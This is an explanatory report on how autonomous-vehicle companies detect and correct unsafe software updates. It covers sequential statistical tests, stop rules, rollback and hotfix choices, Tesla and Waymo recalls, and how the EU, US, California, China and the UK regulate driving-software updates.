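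Releasing to a small group of users first helps much less if the company doesn't regard the behaviour as a fault. In October 2020 Tesla gave its early-access customers a "rolling stop" feature, which let cars pass stop signs without stopping completely. Tesla decided to disable it only in January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator, NHTSA, according to the agency's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. The cars were doing what Tesla had designed them to do, so a longer first stage would probably have made no difference.

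### Checking the results every day

Engineers will want to check the data every day, but an ordinary statistical test keeps its stated false-alarm rate only if they run it once. Suppose they test each week's crashes separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over ten weeks, a normal version has a 40% chance of causing at least one false alarm. If they test the running total instead, that chance still grows with each test, but more slowly.

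Internet companies have the same problem with canary tests, in which they try new software on a small share of their users. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix repeatedly ran tests designed to be run only once. It recommends sequential tests, which keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often developers check the results.

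A simple sequential test for the crash example compares how well the two rates explain the data. After $k$ crashes in $m$ million miles, the ratio is

$$L = \frac{P(k \text{ crashes} \mid \text{2 per million miles})}{P(k \text{ crashes} \mid \text{1 per million miles})} = 2^k e^{-m}$$

Each crash doubles $L$, and each crash-free mile reduces it slightly. If the version is normal, the chance that $L$ will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20. The company can therefore update $L$ continuously and raise the alarm when it reaches 20:

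| Miles driven by the new version | Crashes expected if it is normal | Crashes that raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 6 |
| 2 million | 2 | 8 |
| 5 million | 5 | 12 |
| 10 million | 10 | 19 |

Because the company can now check the results at any time, the alarm at 10 million miles goes off at 19 crashes instead of 16. But the company finds large regressions much sooner. If the new version doubles the crash rate, the alarm goes off after about 8.4 million miles on average. If it makes crashes ten times as common, the alarm takes less than 600,000 miles, or about a day with the whole fleet.

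This test assumes that the company knows the normal crash rate, which changes with the weather and the season. It is better to compare the new version with cars running the old version at the same time. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) presents a sequential test that compares event counts from several versions while the underlying rate changes. If the new version drives 5% of the miles and is as safe as the old one, each crash has a 5% chance of involving the new version, whether or not it's raining. If the new version doubles the risk, the chance rises to about 9.5%.

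The company should assign cars to the two versions at random within each city. If it puts the new version only in its easiest city, the new version will look better than it is.

Averages can also hide a regression. Netflix measures how long a video takes to start, and Lindon and colleagues point out that the average can stay the same while a few users wait far longer. In the same way, a car might brake more gently most of the time but occasionally much too hard. Their method compares the whole distribution. For an undesirable quantity such as braking force, the new version is no worse if

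$$F_{\text{new}}(x) \ge F_{\text{old}}(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of braking events with a force of $x$ or less. Even so, after 1,000 braking events, the basic single-look version of this method has a margin of error of more than 4 percentage points. It could easily miss an increase in violent braking from 0.1% of events to 1%, so engineers should count violent braking separately.

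Crashes are not always independent either, because every car runs the same software. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same truck. Both times, the software wrongly predicted how the truck would move, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). Neither car was carrying riders, and nobody was hurt. A statistical test would count two crashes, although they had one cause. The company should react faster to such a pair than to two unrelated crashes, because other cars nearby may soon make the same mistake.

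### Counting rare situations separately

A per-mile error rate can hide a fault that appears only in a rare situation. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the cars meet one stopped school bus every 15,000 miles. The old version illegally passes one stopped bus in 1,000, and the new version passes one in 20. Running on 5% of the fleet, the new version will take nearly four weeks to meet 50 stopped buses, and it will illegally pass 2 or 3 of them.

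If the cars normally commit 100 traffic violations per million miles, the company should expect about 75 in 750,000 miles. Two or three extra violations at stopped buses will go unnoticed in that total, because it often varies by about 9 by chance. But if the company counts violations per stopped bus, two in the first 50 are a clear warning, because the new version has about a 72% chance of producing at least two and the old version has about a 0.1% chance.

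A company should extend the rollout only after the new version has encountered enough stopped school buses, however many weeks that takes. A four-week stage in July might include none. In 2025, Waymo's faulty release had reached most of the fleet before the first school-bus violation that the company traced to it. To collect encounters faster, a company could send some cars with trained safety drivers to drive near schools.

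### Rollback, hotfix or restriction

A rollback is usually the fastest way to fix a fault that an update introduced, because the old software already exists. Suppose the whole fleet is running the version that doubles the crash rate, and this causes 4 extra injury crashes a week. If the company returns the cars to the old version evenly over three days, it should expect about one more extra injury crash. If it takes a week to write and test a hotfix and then 12 days to install it, it should expect about seven.

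But a rollback can be dangerous too. It brings back every fault that the new release had fixed, including security holes. The company may have changed its maps or replaced a sensor or computer since the old version was in use, without testing the old software with those changes. If the old version isn't approved for some of the roads or weather that the cars now drive in, the company also has to bring back the old limits. The safest preparation is to test the old version with the current maps and hardware before releasing the new one.

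A hotfix keeps the other improvements, but it is another new version, written under time pressure. Tesla's quick hotfix for the false collision warnings was reasonable because the engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and check that it no longer occurred. Engineers who retrain a network to fix a fault cannot be as certain that it is gone.

Companies sometimes add other changes to a hotfix. Waymo released its school-bus hotfix with other changes to how its cars behave around stopped school buses, according to NHTSA's recall report. If violations fall or rise after such a release, it's harder to tell which change was responsible.

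Hotfixes also need a staged rollout, but cars still waiting for the fix keep driving with the fault. TTNews reported that Austin's school district objected to this, saying Waymo was endangering students while it tried to implement a fix. A company can avoid this problem by first keeping its cars away from the dangerous situation, then taking the time to test and install the fix carefully.

Waymo has used such restrictions several times. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it recalled its cars in 2026 because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Before it had a permanent fix, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps, NHTSA reports. Restrictions work even for old weaknesses that a rollback can't remove, such as the trouble with freeway construction zones. But the company has to know where the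 danger is, and the cars have to recognise when they are approaching it.

The recall reports and Waymo's own account show how long corrections have taken to reach the cars:

| Problem | What the company did | When the cars received it |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's false collision warnings, 2021 | Rolled back some cars and switched off features on others within hours, then issued a hotfix | Hotfix from 25 October, all cars by 12 November |
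| Waymo and the towed truck, 2023 | Updated the software without interrupting service | 20 December to 12 January |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | Issued a hotfix | 5 to 17 November |
| Waymo and flooded roads, 2026 | Tightened weather limits and updated maps | By 20 April |
| Waymo and freeway construction, 2026 | Restricted freeway driving, then updated the software | Software from 16 to 29 June |

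A company that owns its cars can install a correction when they return to the depot. Customers' cars may be out of contact for long periods, as Giaimo and Berger point out, so a rollback can miss some of the cars that need it. The company should be able to switch off a dangerous feature until the car has the correction, although this can also remove a protection, as it did with Tesla's automatic emergency braking.

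Stopping the whole fleet makes sense if the fault could kill people and nobody knows when it will appear, but it isn't always the safest choice. In the example, the bad version has 2 injury crashes per million miles. If average human drivers have 4, and passengers switch to cars with human drivers, stopping the fleet could lead to more injury crashes. The increase would be smaller than these rates suggest, because robotaxis drive many miles empty. If the company can safely put the old version back, it should do that rather than keep the bad version running or stop service.

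### Setting stop rules before release

A stop rule specifies, before a rollout begins, which events will pause or reverse it. Without one, managers have to decide after announcing the release, when each new incident is easy to explain away. Waymo follows a preset rollout plan, but Favarò and colleagues don't give the numbers that would stop a rollout.

For the invented fleet, the rules might look like this:

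| Event | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Sequential alarm | Install the release in no more cars and investigate |
| Injury crashes | Sequential alarm | Roll back |
| Illegal passes of stopped school buses | 2 in the first 50 encounters | Roll back, or keep the cars away from school buses |
| The same dangerous mistake by two cars | 2 | Keep all cars away from that place or situation |
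| A death or serious injury | 1 | Pause the rollout and review the crash the same day |

The last rule isn't statistical, because one serious crash is weak evidence about the crash rate, but engineers may find a cause that will hurt someone else. According to Claims Journal, two federal agencies, NHTSA and the NTSB, also opened investigations after a single collision, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

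False alarms become common when there are many rules. If a company watches 20 independent indicators and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a normal release has a 64% chance of setting off at least one. The company could lower each indicator's chance to 0.25%, which keeps the total at or below 5%. In the crash example, $L$ would then have to reach 400, and detecting a doubling of the crash rate would take about 16 million miles instead of 8.4 million.

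Lindon and colleagues favour strict limits on false alarms because false alarms create extra work and delay releases. A car company should tolerate more of them, at least when an alarm only pauses the rollout, since a few days' delay does far less harm than an injury. It can keep the stricter limits for alarms that trigger a rollback. But if alarms are too frequent, staff may start to ignore them.

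The company also needs a rule for when to extend the release. Lindon and colleagues add a second stopping point to their test, reached when any remaining difference is too small to matter. Without it, the test of a good version might never end. How small is small enough depends on the harm, so the company might accept a 5% increase in gentle braking but not a 5% increase in collisions with pedestrians.

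Waymo's trouble on freeways is a good argument for setting low limits on how many incidents it takes to trigger a review. According to the recall report from NHTSA, the company's Field Safety Committee first met about the problem in April 2026, nine days after the first car drove past a ramp closure sign and only after five more had done the same. If one such event had triggered a review, the committee could have met more than a week earlier. In May it met the day after the new incidents.

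The company was slower again in the autumn, when it stopped freeway trips only after California's ban. Rivers reports eight incidents up to 6 November. If the company had set a limit of two incidents in any six weeks, it would have taken the cars off the freeways before the three incidents on 9 November.

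## What the law requires when the software changes

Governments can control software updates before they reach the road or afterwards. The EU relies on type approval, in which an authority certifies each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and a large enough change to the software needs the authority's consent. In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and federal action mostly follows a defect. These are the main rules for updates to an ADS:

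| Place | Approval before an update | Testing and records | Reports afterwards | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | If it affects the approved system | Effect on the approval, test results, software version | Serious events at once, others within a month or a year | Approval and market surveillance authorities |
| US, federal | None | No special rules for updates | Crashes and safety defects | NHTSA, by ordering a recall |
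| California | Only to drive in new conditions | Safety evidence for the permit | Crashes and traffic violations | Department of Motor Vehicles |
| China | For automated driving functions | Tests and an official filing | Safety incidents and defects | Industry ministry and market regulator |
| UK, under a 2024 Act not yet fully in force | Authorisation of the vehicle | Details left to regulations | Details left to regulations | Transport Secretary |

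### When an update needs renewed approval

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where governments agree technical rules for vehicles. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers all software updates, including those a workshop installs by cable. A vehicle maker must have documented procedures for preparing, checking and installing updates, called a software update management system, and an authority must certify that system.

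*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2236* (European Commission, 2022) made Regulation 156 part of EU type approval. Regulation 156 applied first to makers whose updates change approved characteristics of cars already on the road. Since 7 July 2026 it has covered all new vehicles that leave the factory complete. Vehicles that a second company finishes, such as many ambulances, have until 2029.

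For each update, the maker has to record nine things, including the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the maker sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed its checks. None of the nine is a comparison of the new version's driving with the old version's.

The maker must also work out whether the update affects the existing approval. UNECE lists three possible reasons:

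- The maker would have to change the documents it filed for approval.
- The earlier test results no longer cover the vehicle.
- The update changes a function in a way that affects the approval.

If one of these applies, the maker goes to the approval authority, which can leave the approval as it is, extend it (usually after more tests) or require a new one. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, pointed out that national registration laws must also allow such changes to cars that people already own.

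A new dashboard symbol would normally need no further approval. A retrained driving network is harder to classify. Its design and permitted roads may still match the filed documents exactly, but any of its behaviour may have changed, so the earlier test results are weak evidence about it. On that basis, a strict reading of the rules would require most retrained networks to go back to the authority.

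In practice, the maker is the first to judge whether a change is large, and Regulation 156 gives no measurable threshold for this. The UN group that writes the rules for automated driving still had "system updates and thresholds" on its list of future work in May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

Regulation 156 requires that a car be able to return to its previous software or reach a safe state if an installation fails or stops halfway. This requirement does not cover a version that installs correctly but drives badly.

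### Driverless vehicles in the EU

An ADS that drives without supervision must also meet *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. Under the small-series scheme, makers can register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, which also limits how many people a bad update could endanger. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible only for automated parking, at up to 30 km/h.

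To gain approval, the maker must show that the ADS will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. An ADS that was safer than human drivers on average but riskier around cyclists would therefore fail. Simulation alone is not enough for approval. The authority checks a sample of the maker's evidence, and runs or watches tests on a track and on the road.

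After approval, the maker must notify the authorities of serious crashes "without delay". It must report some other events within a month, including a software change that corrects a newly discovered and unreasonable risk. This rule would probably cover a hotfix like the one for Waymo's school-bus fault, even though nobody had crashed.

Every year, the maker must also show that the system's performance on the road is consistent with what the authority assessed before the vehicles entered the market. The car must record which software version was running at each collision or emergency manoeuvre, so investigators can tell whether problems began with a particular release. This is hard to do if a company reports only a total for its whole fleet.

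If the maker doesn't immediately correct major faults in its safety procedures, the authority must withdraw the maker's safety-management certificate and may then withdraw the vehicle's approval. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) covers market surveillance as well as approval, and lets national authorities order corrections or a recall.

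### Learning after approval

EU law doesn't forbid an approved automated driving system (ADS) from continuing to learn. The European Commission requires makers that use "continuous learning algorithms" to document how those algorithms process data. The software's identification must also change whenever a new version alters a function that the regulation covers.

A network that adjusted its own weights on every trip would be hard to fit into this system, because each car would soon have its own untested version. It would be much easier for a company to let the software learn in a data centre and treat each result as an ordinary update.

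### The new UN rules for automated driving

The UNECE forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because governments belong to two different treaties. Draft UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals. The other text is a global technical regulation that countries such as the United States and China can write into their own regulatory systems.

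Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. The earliest date is therefore the end of January 2027.

Both texts rely more on the maker's safety case, safety management and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The maker must show that no unreasonable risk remains. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that authorities can demand audits, demonstrations or more tests if they doubt the evidence. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* (2026) describes the required standard of driving as at least that of a competent human driver.

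This approach suits software that changes often, because a maker can revise a safety case for each release, while a fixed list of tests soon goes out of date. It also leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reads the safety case. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning that would need further refinement as the technology matures.

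### Recalls in the United States

US federal law does not require a company to get approval before updating its driving software. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes and airbags but not how well an ADS drives.

A software fault leads to a recall if it is a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. Courts have looked for more than a trivial number of failures in ordinary use. Once a maker decides that such a defect exists, it must report it to NHTSA within five working days. It must also notify the owners and fix the defect free of charge. This procedure is legally a recall even if the cars never go to a workshop.

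A company must report a safety defect even after fixing it. Waymo could therefore file its school-bus recall in December 2025 for cars it had finished correcting in November. NHTSA had insisted on this duty in October 2021, when it asked Tesla why it hadn't filed a recall for an update that helped cars detect emergency lights.

A recall filed after the fix still has some use. It puts the fault on the public record and gives NHTSA a specific remedy to check, as the agency is now doing with Waymo's. Other companies also learn about a mistake that their own cars might make.

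If a maker refuses to act, NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. The agency must first give the maker a chance to respond, and the maker can challenge the order in court. This process can take far longer than it takes a bad release to reach a whole fleet, so fast corrections usually depend on the maker.

NHTSA also collects crash reports under a standing order it first issued in 2021. The 2025 version requires companies to report the most serious crashes within five days and many lesser ones monthly. It covers crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The report form includes a field for the software version, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep it confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare releases.

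Crash reports can't reveal a fault that hasn't yet caused a crash. Waymo knew of no collisions linked to the school-bus fault, so NHTSA would not have learned of it from reports filed under the order.

### Proposals for a federal safety case

The SELF DRIVE Act (*H.R. 7390*), a bill Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would require more evidence in advance. Makers would have to prepare a safety case for each ADS and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

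Under the draft that Smart Cities Dive described in January, makers could certify their own safety cases without NHTSA's approval. States could not regulate an ADS that had a safety case on file, although they might keep some control over vehicles already in use.

A subcommittee passed the bill by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, and Congress Docket (2026) listed no later action by June. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce was also working on a wider Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, according to Holland & Knight (2026). NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and one possible chapter of the guidance covers safety management systems. Because the guidance is voluntary, it would not require companies to produce a safety case.

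The bill also leaves out systems that need a supervising driver, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). In testimony for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) called this the "Level 2 Loophole", after the industry's name for that degree of automation. Updates to supervised systems can be dangerous too, especially if they move mistakes to places where drivers have stopped expecting them. The European Union, by contrast, added driver-assistance systems to its approval scheme for whole vehicles in 2026.

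### California's permits

California requires permits to operate an ADS on public roads. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the vehicles to the public. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to carry passengers.

In California, a company must apply to the department before it extends the conditions its cars may drive in, for example to higher speeds or new areas. It doesn't need a new permit for each software release within the existing limits, so the company decides when to change the software.

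The department can act quickly once a danger appears, because it can suspend or restrict a permit without first proving a defect under federal law. It used this power to keep Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways. Starting in July 2026, a state law passed in 2024 also lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These notices can draw attention to a fault before it causes a crash.

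If Congress passed the SELF DRIVE Act in the form Smart Cities Dive described, states would lose some of this control. California might still be able to impose a freeway ban, depending on how broadly courts read the exception for vehicles already in use.

### China and the United Kingdom

Since 2021, China has required carmakers to get official approval before adding or updating automated driving functions over the air. In February 2025 the industry ministry and the market regulator tightened the rules for updates in general. Carmakers must test an update thoroughly and file it with the authorities before release, and they may not use updates to hide defects. That April the ministry told carmakers to stop testing unfinished driver-assistance features on their customers.

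Mandatory standards now support these instructions. One on software updates, similar in purpose to UN Regulation 156, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Another, which China published on 30 July 2026 according to GlobalAutoRegs, covers the ADS itself. It will apply to new types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. Until it takes effect, regulation depends mainly on the approval and filing rules.

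The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up an authorisation system for self-driving vehicles. To pass the Act's test, a vehicle must drive itself "safely and legally", which includes an acceptably low risk of committing traffic offences. Safety principles under the Act must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Transport Secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

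Most of the scheme is not yet in place. In June 2025 the government set a target of bringing the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for small pilot services from spring 2026. IGARR's *Regulatorische Neuigkeiten aus der Automobilbranche* reports new marketing legislation that lets companies describe only authorised vehicles as self-driving. The regulations will have to specify which software changes require a company to return to the authorities. For updates generally, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* directs makers to UN Regulation 156 and names ISO 24089, an engineering standard, as the regulation's closest counterpart.

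### Approval in advance or correction afterwards

Advance approval can catch missing evidence, a badly designed test or a change the maker wrongly considered minor. The reviewer also has no release date to meet. But an authority that samples the maker's tests will probably miss a fault that appears only in a rare situation. Correction after release can deal with faults nobody foresaw, though only after the public has been exposed to them.

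Approval also delays improvements. Suppose that a company issues nine releases a year and that each would prevent an average of 0.5 injury crashes a week. One of the nine also contains a regression that would cause 10 extra injury crashes before the company withdrew it. (All these numbers are invented.) If approval takes four weeks, the delay costs

$$9 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 18 \text{ injury crashes a year}$$

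If the authority has a 50% chance of catching the regression, approval prevents 5 injury crashes a year on average, so a four-week wait does more harm than good. If approval takes only one week, the delay leads to 4.5 injury crashes, and approval is slightly worthwhile. A worse regression, one that would cause 100 extra injury crashes, would justify the four-week wait.

An authority can avoid part of this burden by matching the review to the type of change. A company should be able to take cars off dangerous roads immediately, and to reinstall an approved earlier version if it still works with the current maps and hardware. A small, well-understood hotfix could have a short review, while a newly trained driving network should have a longer one.

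In the United States, the argument is mostly about who should judge safety. *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026) reports that Latta wants national standards to replace a growing set of state restrictions. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association supports the bill, which would require federal standards by September 2027 (Legis1, *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*). One national standard makes sense because a car shouldn't need different software on each side of a state line. This is a weaker argument for letting companies certify their own safety, because a company that has overlooked a fault in its tests will probably overlook it in its safety case too.

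Not all carmakers oppose outside review. OICA, the international carmakers' association, welcomed the UN rules because they work with both type approval and self-certification, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs. Carmakers that sell in many countries have a strong interest in preparing one set of evidence for every country.

### Whether a worse release is legal

None of these regulatory systems has a general rule against releasing software that is worse than the previous version but still meets the minimum requirements. The EU comes closest, because it requires manufacturers to take the state of the art into account when they set their safety criteria, and to report each year that performance has not fallen short of what the authority originally assessed.

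That yearly comparison can miss an update that makes the system less safe. Suppose an ADS had 1.2 injury crashes per million miles when it was approved, and later releases reduced the rate to 0.8. If a new release raises it to 1.1, the system is still safer than at approval, although its injury crash rate has risen by more than a third.

The minimum itself can allow safety to decline even more. The European Commission suggests a limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers can use another measure if they justify it. At an average of 25 mph, this is one death per 250 million miles. A company could replace a release that causes one death per billion miles with one that causes one per 300 million, more than tripling the risk, and still meet the limit.

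In the United States, a defect must pose an unreasonable risk, and being worse than the last version doesn't prove that an update does. But a regression could matter in a lawsuit. In many states, an injured person can argue that a product was defective because a reasonable, safer design was available. The previous release might be such a design, especially if the company had already used it on the same roads and could have kept it. The prospect of damages gives companies a reason to avoid regressions, but a court would normally consider the question only after someone had been hurt.

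Regulators could close much of this gap by requiring makers to report each release's results alongside those of the best earlier release. The EU already requires cars to record the software version at each collision, so some of the necessary data exists. Authorities would also need to know how many miles each version drove and how many times it encountered rare hazards, such as stopped school buses.
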